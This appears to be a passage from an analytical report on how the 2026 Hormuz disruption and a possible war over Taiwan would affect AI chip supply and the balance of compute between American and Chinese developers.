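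Helium looked more worrying, because the Gulf supplies about a third of it and fabs use it to cool wafers. According to one source in the study, chipmakers use 24 per cent of the world's helium. The remaining two thirds of supply would therefore be more than enough for them if they could outbid other users and get the gas to their fabs. Experts who spoke to the New York Times thought they could, though the logistics might be difficult. The author admitted knowing less about helium than about the economics of AI.

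#### Data centres and investment

The study rated the risks to data centres and investment higher than the risk to fabs. Existing data centres would keep running, since renting out an H100 earns about 15 times as much as its power costs. New ones in Europe and Asia were more vulnerable, because a 10 to 20 per cent increase in total costs could be enough to cancel some projects. American data centres were largely safe because the country's gas export terminals were already full, so foreign buyers couldn't bid up American gas prices.

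Iran had also attacked data centres in the Gulf and threatened Stargate UAE, a site under construction for OpenAI with a planned capacity of more than one gigawatt. The author doubted that the Gulf would ever have hosted more than about 10 per cent of the world's AI data centres. Losing Gulf investment seemed a more important direct effect, but that investment amounted to tens of billions of dollars a year, while total spending on AI infrastructure might soon exceed $1 trillion.

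All of this assumed that the war would not escalate dramatically or cause a severe recession.

### What happened after April

The disruption lasted long enough to be a real test. Iran lifted its blockade in mid-June, but its Revolutionary Guard declared the strait shut again within days, according to MarineLink's *Qatari LNG Carriers Re-Enter Hormuz as Traffic Through Strait Slumps* (2026). Ship-tracking data showed no Qatar-linked gas tankers passing through in August, though some may have switched off their transponders. MarineLink's *Qatar-Linked LNG Tankers Resume Hormuz Transits* (2026) reports that traffic began to pick up in September. gCaptain's *More LNG Getting Through Hormuz as Producers Push for Transits* (2026) reports that gas was still scarce that month and prices were surging.

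Taiwan's chipmakers were more exposed to the helium shortage than the worldwide figures suggested. *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (Hsiao, 2026) reported that they bought nearly 88 per cent of their imported rare gases from Qatar in 2025, up from 46 per cent four years earlier. Japan's largest industrial gas supplier raised helium prices by more than 30 per cent on average from July, according to *China moves to build helium reserve* (DIGITIMES, 2026). China temporarily banned helium exports on 10 July, and Hsiao thought this could tighten the market further (*China's temporary helium export ban*, 2026).

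Chipmakers found other suppliers. By mid-July the United States had become the main source of helium and other noble gases for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, according to customs data in *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan* (Wang, 2026). Some people in the industry remained worried, as in an interview published at the end of that month in *Helium shock threatens advanced chipmaking as Asia shifts dependence to the US* (Yu, 2026).

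In November, about 30 per cent of the world's helium supply was still missing, according to Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026). A chemist it interviewed had not heard of any company closing a plant. One American chipmaker, Polar Semiconductor, said one of its three suppliers was rationing deliveries.

AI chip output grew quickly throughout, and Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to October was twice that of a year earlier. Epoch AI's main prediction has therefore held up well. The war may still have reduced output slightly, since no one knows how many chips the industry would have made without it. But when TSMC and SK Hynix explain why they can't meet demand, they cite tools and the difficulty of adding capacity, not helium.

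### When can money solve a shortage?

AI companies can avoid a shortage by outbidding other buyers if those buyers normally use most of the scarce input and can do without it. If AI companies normally use a fraction *a* of the supply, they can still buy all they need until more than 1 − *a* of the supply is lost. The table applies this to five inputs.

| Input | Main user and its share | Largest loss that outbidding could cover |
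|---|---|---|
| Electricity in Taiwan | TSMC, about 8% (2024) | 92% |
| Leading-edge wafers | Four American AI chip designers, about 12% (2025) | 88% |
| Helium | All chipmakers, about 24% | 76% |
| CoWoS packaging | The same four designers, 80–85% (late 2025) | 15–20% |
| HBM | The same four designers, nearly all (late 2025) | Almost none |

These are upper limits. A blockade that left Taiwan with 20 per cent of its electricity, as in CSIS's war games, would stop the fabs even though TSMC needs less than half of that amount, because a government would not let a chipmaker buy power that hospitals and water pumps need. During the Hormuz closure, Taiwan could buy gas and helium from other countries, but in a blockade no supplier could get a ship through at any price. The good outcome in 2026 is therefore weak evidence about a conflict over Taiwan.

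The input's share of a chip's cost matters less than how much of the input is available. Memory makes up about 63 per cent of component costs, so if HBM doubled in price, the $40,000 chip in Epoch AI's example would cost Nvidia about $6,300 more to make, which its $30,000 gross profit could cover. But the higher price would not produce more HBM for months or years, and until then it would mainly determine which companies got the chips.

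### Shortages that are already in the trend

Processors, packaging and HBM have all been in tight supply since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*. The 2.5-fold yearly growth in chip supply since 2024 therefore already reflects those shortages. A forecaster who extrapolates that rate and then lowers it for an ordinary memory shortage counts the shortage twice.

A further adjustment makes sense only if future shortages are likely to be worse than past ones. SK Hynix's forecast for 2027 and ASML's for 2027 and 2028 give some reason to expect this. If new supply grew twofold instead of 2.5-fold for one year, then returned to 2.5-fold growth, compute would arrive about three months late. Forecasters who already assume slower growth because of tools or memory, as Romeo Dean and Europe 2031 do, would count the same delay twice if they added these three months.

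The trend covers only a few years, during which no major AI chip or memory maker has lost a large part of its capacity. A forecaster should therefore add the risk of such a loss separately, as a probability multiplied by a delay. If an accident at a memory maker cut the supply of new AI chips by a third throughout 2027, compute would be about three months behind the trend at the end of the year. If such an accident has a 2 per cent chance of happening each year, the chance over four years is about 8 per cent, and the average arrival date of an AI milestone becomes about a week later.

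## Would American and Chinese AI developers be hit equally?

If a war cut off Taiwan's chips, American AI developers would lose far more new compute than Chinese developers, because they buy far more. But the United States has about seven times as much compute installed as China, and China's own factories are too small to close that gap quickly. American developers would probably still lead three years later, unless Chinese chip production grew much faster than forecasters expect or China got TSMC's fabs running.

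### Each country's share of compute

Estimates of China's share of the world's AI compute range from about 5 to 12 per cent, depending on what they count. Epoch AI estimates 72 per cent for the United States and about 10 per cent for China, based on customs records and Chinese production data. Europe 2031 uses chip ownership data and gives China about 5 per cent in H100-equivalents but 11 per cent in gigawatts. The gigawatt figure is higher because Chinese chips use more electricity for the same work, so it is a poor guide to how much AI research China can do.

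Smuggling may explain much of the difference between 5 and 10 per cent. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total. That implies a total of about 2 million, or 10 per cent of all AI chips sold by then. But the number smuggled could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The Federal Reserve (2026) treats counts of verified Chinese computing clusters as lower bounds because China discloses little. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calls the question unanswered and estimates the total both by counting every chip China could have obtained and by working back from the compute its AI models need.

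*Recursive Self-Denial*, by the research firm Rhodium Group, puts the American stock of compute at about six times what Chinese firms can use, before any tightening of American controls. The Chinese figure includes compute rented abroad. If the United States has 72 per cent of the world's compute, Chinese firms can use about 12 per cent.

China makes a much smaller share of new supply. Epoch AI expects Huawei's output as a share of Nvidia's to fall from less than 4 per cent in 2026 to around 1 per cent by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper, cites an analysis that puts the share at 4 per cent in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. If Nvidia's output grows 2.5-fold a year, Huawei's grows only about 1.25-fold a year under both forecasts.

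The Hudson Institute, an American think tank, cites an estimate that the United States will produce the equivalent of 6.89 million of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, and that Huawei will produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000. But TSMC makes nearly all of the chips counted as American, mostly in Taiwan. The United States is therefore far ahead in peacetime but could lose much of its supply in a war.

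### Where China gets its compute

TSMC probably made most of the AI chips now in use in China. It made the Nvidia chips, both the ones Chinese companies bought legally and the ones they smuggled, and Huawei built many of its own chips with TSMC dies. A war would stop further deliveries, but the installed chips would keep running.

Trade records give some idea of the smuggling. According to Epoch AI, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. American prosecutors have also charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China.

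Chinese companies also rent American chips in other countries. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their leading models in data centres in Southeast Asia. Epoch AI leaves this compute out of its smuggling estimate because the chips never enter China.

Until November 2026, American rules restricted the sale of these chips but not their remote use. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) then issued a rule to close that gap, as BIS (2026) explains. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule took effect on 19 November and makes three changes:

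- Advanced chips need a licence if they go into data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China.
- Shipments of advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand need a licence, with an exception for qualifying American companies.
- Chip designers without American approval will find it harder to have foreign fabs and packaging firms make advanced chips for them.

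In a war, the United States could cut off China's rented compute faster than any other part of its supply. Rhodium Group estimates that the American lead in compute would peak at sevenfold in 2027 if Washington let Chinese firms rent from American cloud companies, but would reach twelvefold if Washington strictly enforced controls on renting and smuggling and withdrew licences for H200 sales. If the American total is the same in both cases, strict enforcement would leave Chinese firms with about 40 per cent less compute. Washington would probably be at least that strict in a war over Taiwan.

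Huawei and its chipmaker, SMIC, could continue production without Taiwan, but China still can't make enough high-bandwidth memory, and export controls on chipmaking tools raise its costs. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, so developers prefer Western chips when they can get them. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

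### Who would lose more?

The United States would lose far more new supply than China. On the sales trend used earlier, the world bought about 33 million H100-equivalents in 2026, so the American share was about 24 million. A 90 per cent cut lasting a year would deprive the country of over 21 million H100-equivalents, about four times all the compute in China.

The Council on Foreign Relations argues that competition over AI has made Taiwan more important to Washington but changed little for Beijing. American companies are also still becoming more dependent on Taiwan. For example, TSMC makes OpenAI's first in-house chip, Jalapeño.

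The United States might keep much of its lead because China would also lose access to chips. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* predicts that Washington would almost certainly stop selling chips to China and crack down on smuggling. American companies would still have Intel and TSMC's Arizona fab. If each side then disabled the other's fabs, the larger American stock of chips would become an advantage. But the author is quite unsure who would come out ahead, and thinks Chinese production would be hard to stop without bombing it.

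Both arguments can be right. The United States could lose most of its new supply and still have much more compute than China because of the chips it already had. The world had 53 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026. Based on Epoch AI's figures for each country's share, about 38 million of them were in the United States and 5.3 million in China.

Epoch AI also estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to chip supply shocks as the United States. It made this estimate by tracing chips through tables of what each industry buys from others, so the figure appears to measure the effect on the whole economy. The estimate does not necessarily contradict the first argument, because China can be more exposed in electronics and cars while its AI developers are less exposed than American ones.

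China could also slow the American recovery by banning exports of chipmaking supplies. According to *New report shows US chip industry’s reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026), more than 5 per cent of the equipment and materials supplied to American chipmakers comes from China, which also has about 90 per cent of the rare earths that chipmaking needs. A ban would affect Intel and the Arizona fabs when the United States most needed them. Chinese fabs have a similar weakness, since they still depend on foreign companies for some tools and maintenance.

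### How much is a compute lead worth?

Anthropic expects a large lead in compute to produce a lead in AI, because more compute allows more experiments, which lead to better algorithms. It expects this effect to grow as AI does more of the research. Its paper describes two scenarios for 2028. In the first, the United States has tightened export controls and stopped Chinese companies from training on the outputs of American models, a technique called distillation, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead as a result. In the second, the loopholes remain and Chinese models are only a few months behind.

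Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it has a commercial interest in these policies. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* questions the assumption that the next two years will decide the competition. It points out that Dario Amodei earlier expected the decisive kind of AI in 2026 or 2027.

Neither scenario includes a war over Taiwan, although the first depends heavily on the island. In the first scenario, the American lead grows partly because new chipmaking capacity opens in the United States and allied countries. A war would halt most of that growth. The paper also says that an overwhelming American lead would deter aggression, but Ben Thompson thinks it would give China a reason to destroy TSMC.

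America's lead in AI is smaller than its present lead in compute would suggest. A sevenfold difference in compute equals just over two years of growth at 2.5-fold a year, yet Anthropic puts American models only "at least several months" ahead. Distillation and good Chinese research probably explain some of this discrepancy. A war might also end much of the distillation, if American companies blocked Chinese users, so China could fall further behind even if the ratio of compute stayed the same.

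### A captured fab is different from a settlement

China could obtain Taiwan's chips by capturing working fabs or by reaching a settlement that lets it buy them. Even if China got the same number of chips either way, the United States would be much better off with a settlement, because it would keep receiving chips too.

Suppose that China's own chipmakers produced about 0.8 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and increase their output 1.25-fold a year, while production outside China stays at about 33 million a year. If a settlement splits the production outside China equally between the two countries, three years later the United States has 88 million H100-equivalents and China has 59 million. If China instead captures the fabs and runs them at half speed for itself, it also has 59 million, but American companies then depend on new factories elsewhere. If those factories supply 2 million in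 the first year and double their output each year, the United States has only 52 million.

It is very optimistic to assume that captured fabs would run at half speed, because they would likely lose staff, tools and foreign parts. If they ran at a tenth of their former output, China would have about 19 million H100-equivalents after three years, and the United States would still have 2.7 times as many. Forecasters should therefore give captured fabs much less weight than their value to China would suggest.

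A settlement might give China a limited number of chips instead of half of TSMC's output. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that selling China 3 million H200s in 2026 would give it more compute than it could make at home until 2028 or 2029. The sale would add about 3 million H100-equivalents, one and a half times China's total stock at the end of 2025. This would narrow the American lead considerably but not end it.

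*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* also warns that technology from TSMC or ASML could be shared with China. That would probably matter more than a single sale of chips, which would add a fixed amount to China's stock, because EUV machines and the knowledge to use them could make China's own chip production grow faster for years.

Chinese companies might also struggle to pay for half of TSMC's output. According to Epoch AI, China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together. The Chinese government would probably have to provide much of the money.

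### A simulation of the race after an invasion

The forum post *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI* calculates how an invasion would affect AI 2027's two fictional companies, America's OpenBrain and China's DeepCent. In May 2025 OpenBrain performs 6.4 × 10^26 operations a month, about nine times as many as DeepCent. OpenBrain's compute grows 3.4-fold a year and DeepCent's grows fivefold, so without a war DeepCent would catch up in January 2031.

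The modeled invasion comes in March or November 2026. Neither happened, but the method still works for later dates. The invasion cuts OpenBrain's new supply 18-fold, the top of the range given earlier, before growth resumes. DeepCent also benefits from merging with its domestic rivals in May 2026, which multiplies its compute by 2.5. OpenBrain's merger, immediately after the invasion, multiplies its compute by the same factor.

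The simulation uses two rules for turning compute into AI progress:

- **Square root:** four times the compute gives twice the monthly progress. The author bases this on AI 2027's estimate that compute and better algorithms have each supplied about half of past progress.
- **Linear:** four times the compute gives four times the monthly progress. The author thinks this fits better once AI does the research, because compute then determines how much work the AI researchers can do.

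Under the square-root rule, OpenBrain's early lead keeps it ahead despite the invasion, unless China steals one of its models in January 2027. After such a theft, the American lead shrinks to eight months if the invasion was in November 2026, or three months if it was in March.

The linear rule is worse for the United States because it gives more weight to large amounts of compute late in the race. After a November invasion, the two companies' total operations are equal 41 months after the start, in late 2028. If OpenBrain doesn't receive its rivals' chips, the totals are equal after 33 months.

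#### China's supply never falls

The post says that an invasion would force both countries to rely on domestic chips, but its code cuts only the American supply. DeepCent's supply keeps growing fivefold a year, even though AI 2027's figures for China include smuggled chips, many of which would no longer arrive.

The result depends largely on this assumption. The next table shows when DeepCent's monthly compute would overtake OpenBrain's if the assumption changes but the simulation's other settings, including a November 2026 invasion and both mergers, stay the same.

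| DeepCent's new supply after the invasion | DeepCent overtakes after |
|---|---|
| Grows fivefold a year without interruption (the simulation's assumption) | 13 months |
| Falls by half, then grows fivefold a year | 18 months |
| Falls 18-fold, like OpenBrain's, then grows fivefold a year | More than 4 years |
| Stays at its level on the day of the invasion | Never |

An 18-fold cut would reduce American production in 2026 to about 380,000 B300-equivalents, based on estimates that the Hudson Institute cites. That is still two to six times Huawei's production, so the cut alone would not put China ahead in new supply. China overtakes in the simulation because its supply then grows fivefold a year, whereas the Huawei forecasts imply 1.25-fold growth.

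### Taiwan in the Intelligence Rising games

In Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game in which teams act as governments and AI companies, Taiwan "often comes up but is not determinative", according to Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024). Their paper, *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, draws on the experience of the three people who led 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024. Players sometimes used military force before the final stage, mostly over Taiwan, and this could reduce the supply of chips. The shortages slowed AI development without stopping it and made the situation less stable.

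Several teams often reached the most advanced AI at the same time. When one side was about to win, the losing side often used military action to stop it from deploying its AI. Thompson predicts China would do something similar.

The games are weak evidence about how much a chip shortage would slow AI, because the designers' rules largely determine the size of the slowdown. They are better evidence about what people might do. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that outright nationalisation was easier in China, while American players more often formed partnerships between government and companies. In the forum simulation, China combines its companies' chips in May 2026 whether or not a war has begun, while the United States does so only after the invasion.

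China has already begun pooling computing power across the country through a national network launched in 2022, according to CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*. But a network of many separate data centres is better suited to serving users or running small experiments than to training one very large model.

### Differences between developers

Companies in the same country would also fare very differently. The table shows how much compute the five leading American developers used in December 2025, according to Epoch AI, and who owns the chips.

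| Developer | Compute used (H100-equivalents, 90 per cent range) | Owner of the chips |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.3–2.2 million | Mostly cloud companies |
| Google DeepMind | 1.0–2.5 million | Its parent, Google |
| Anthropic | 0.8–1.7 million | Mostly cloud companies |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 0.6–1.6 million | Its parent, Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.6–0.7 million | Mostly its parent, SpaceX |

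Google DeepMind looks best placed for a long halt in chip supply, because Google could give it chips that now serve cloud customers or run other products. Meta could similarly reassign the chips it uses to select advertisements. SpaceX rents some of its data centres to Anthropic and Google, so it could eventually take back compute that its competitors use.

How badly OpenAI and Anthropic were hit would depend on their contracts. If deliveries stopped, developers that had planned to grow faster would fall further short of their plans. OpenAI would fall the furthest short, since it committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as the year before.

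A developer with enough money could rent from smaller cloud companies. The largest of these, CoreWeave, has 850 megawatts of active data centres, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents with 1.9 gigawatts, so at the same ratio CoreWeave has nearly 0.8 million. That is more than SpaceXAI used, though some of CoreWeave's chips already serve OpenAI or other leading developers. Compute in projects backed by foreign governments would be harder to get, because the governments might want the chips for their own countries. These projects accounted for about 15 per cent of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025.

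ByteDance and Alibaba would be among the first Chinese companies to suffer, because the United States could order foreign data centres to stop serving them. Companies with chips inside China would keep those chips, regardless of how they had obtained them. Huawei could decide who received its new chips, unless the government decided first.

### Who leads after one, three and five years?

The next table gives the ratio of American to Chinese compute after a war that destroys Taiwan's fabs at the end of 2026. American compute starts at 38 million H100-equivalents and Chinese compute at 5.3 million, assuming no chips wear out. As before, American companies receive 2 million new H100-equivalents in the first year, and that number doubles every year, so their supply returns to its pre-war level during the fifth year. Chinese production starts from 0.8 million H100-equivalents in 2026.

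| Growth of Chinese production | After one year | After three years | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25-fold a year | 6.3 | 5.7 | 7.4 |
| Twofold a year | 5.8 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| Threefold a year | 5.2 | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| Fivefold a year | 4.3 | 0.4 | 0.03 |

After one year, the United States leads in every row because the chips already installed matter far more than any new ones either country can make. The result would change only if one side lost the use of its chips, for example through attacks on data centres or power plants. How well each government pools its companies' chips could decide which single project is ahead.

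After three years, whether China gets ahead depends mostly on how fast its production grows. A shortage of high-bandwidth memory would probably keep growth well below threefold a year. Fivefold growth looks impossible to sustain, because by the fifth year China would have to make about 75 times as much compute as the whole world bought in 2026. Captured fabs could also put China ahead by this point, but only if they ran at about half their former output or more.

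After five years, the speed of the American recovery matters as much as China's growth. If American companies received only 2 million H100-equivalents a year, perhaps because of sabotage or a lack of Chinese materials, China would overtake them even if its production only doubled every year. Large technology concessions in a settlement would also have had time to raise Chinese production.

The first column matters most to anyone who expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, because the chips already installed would still determine who had more compute. Someone who expects it in the 2030s has to forecast the growth of two chip industries, and small differences in their growth rates can change who has more compute.
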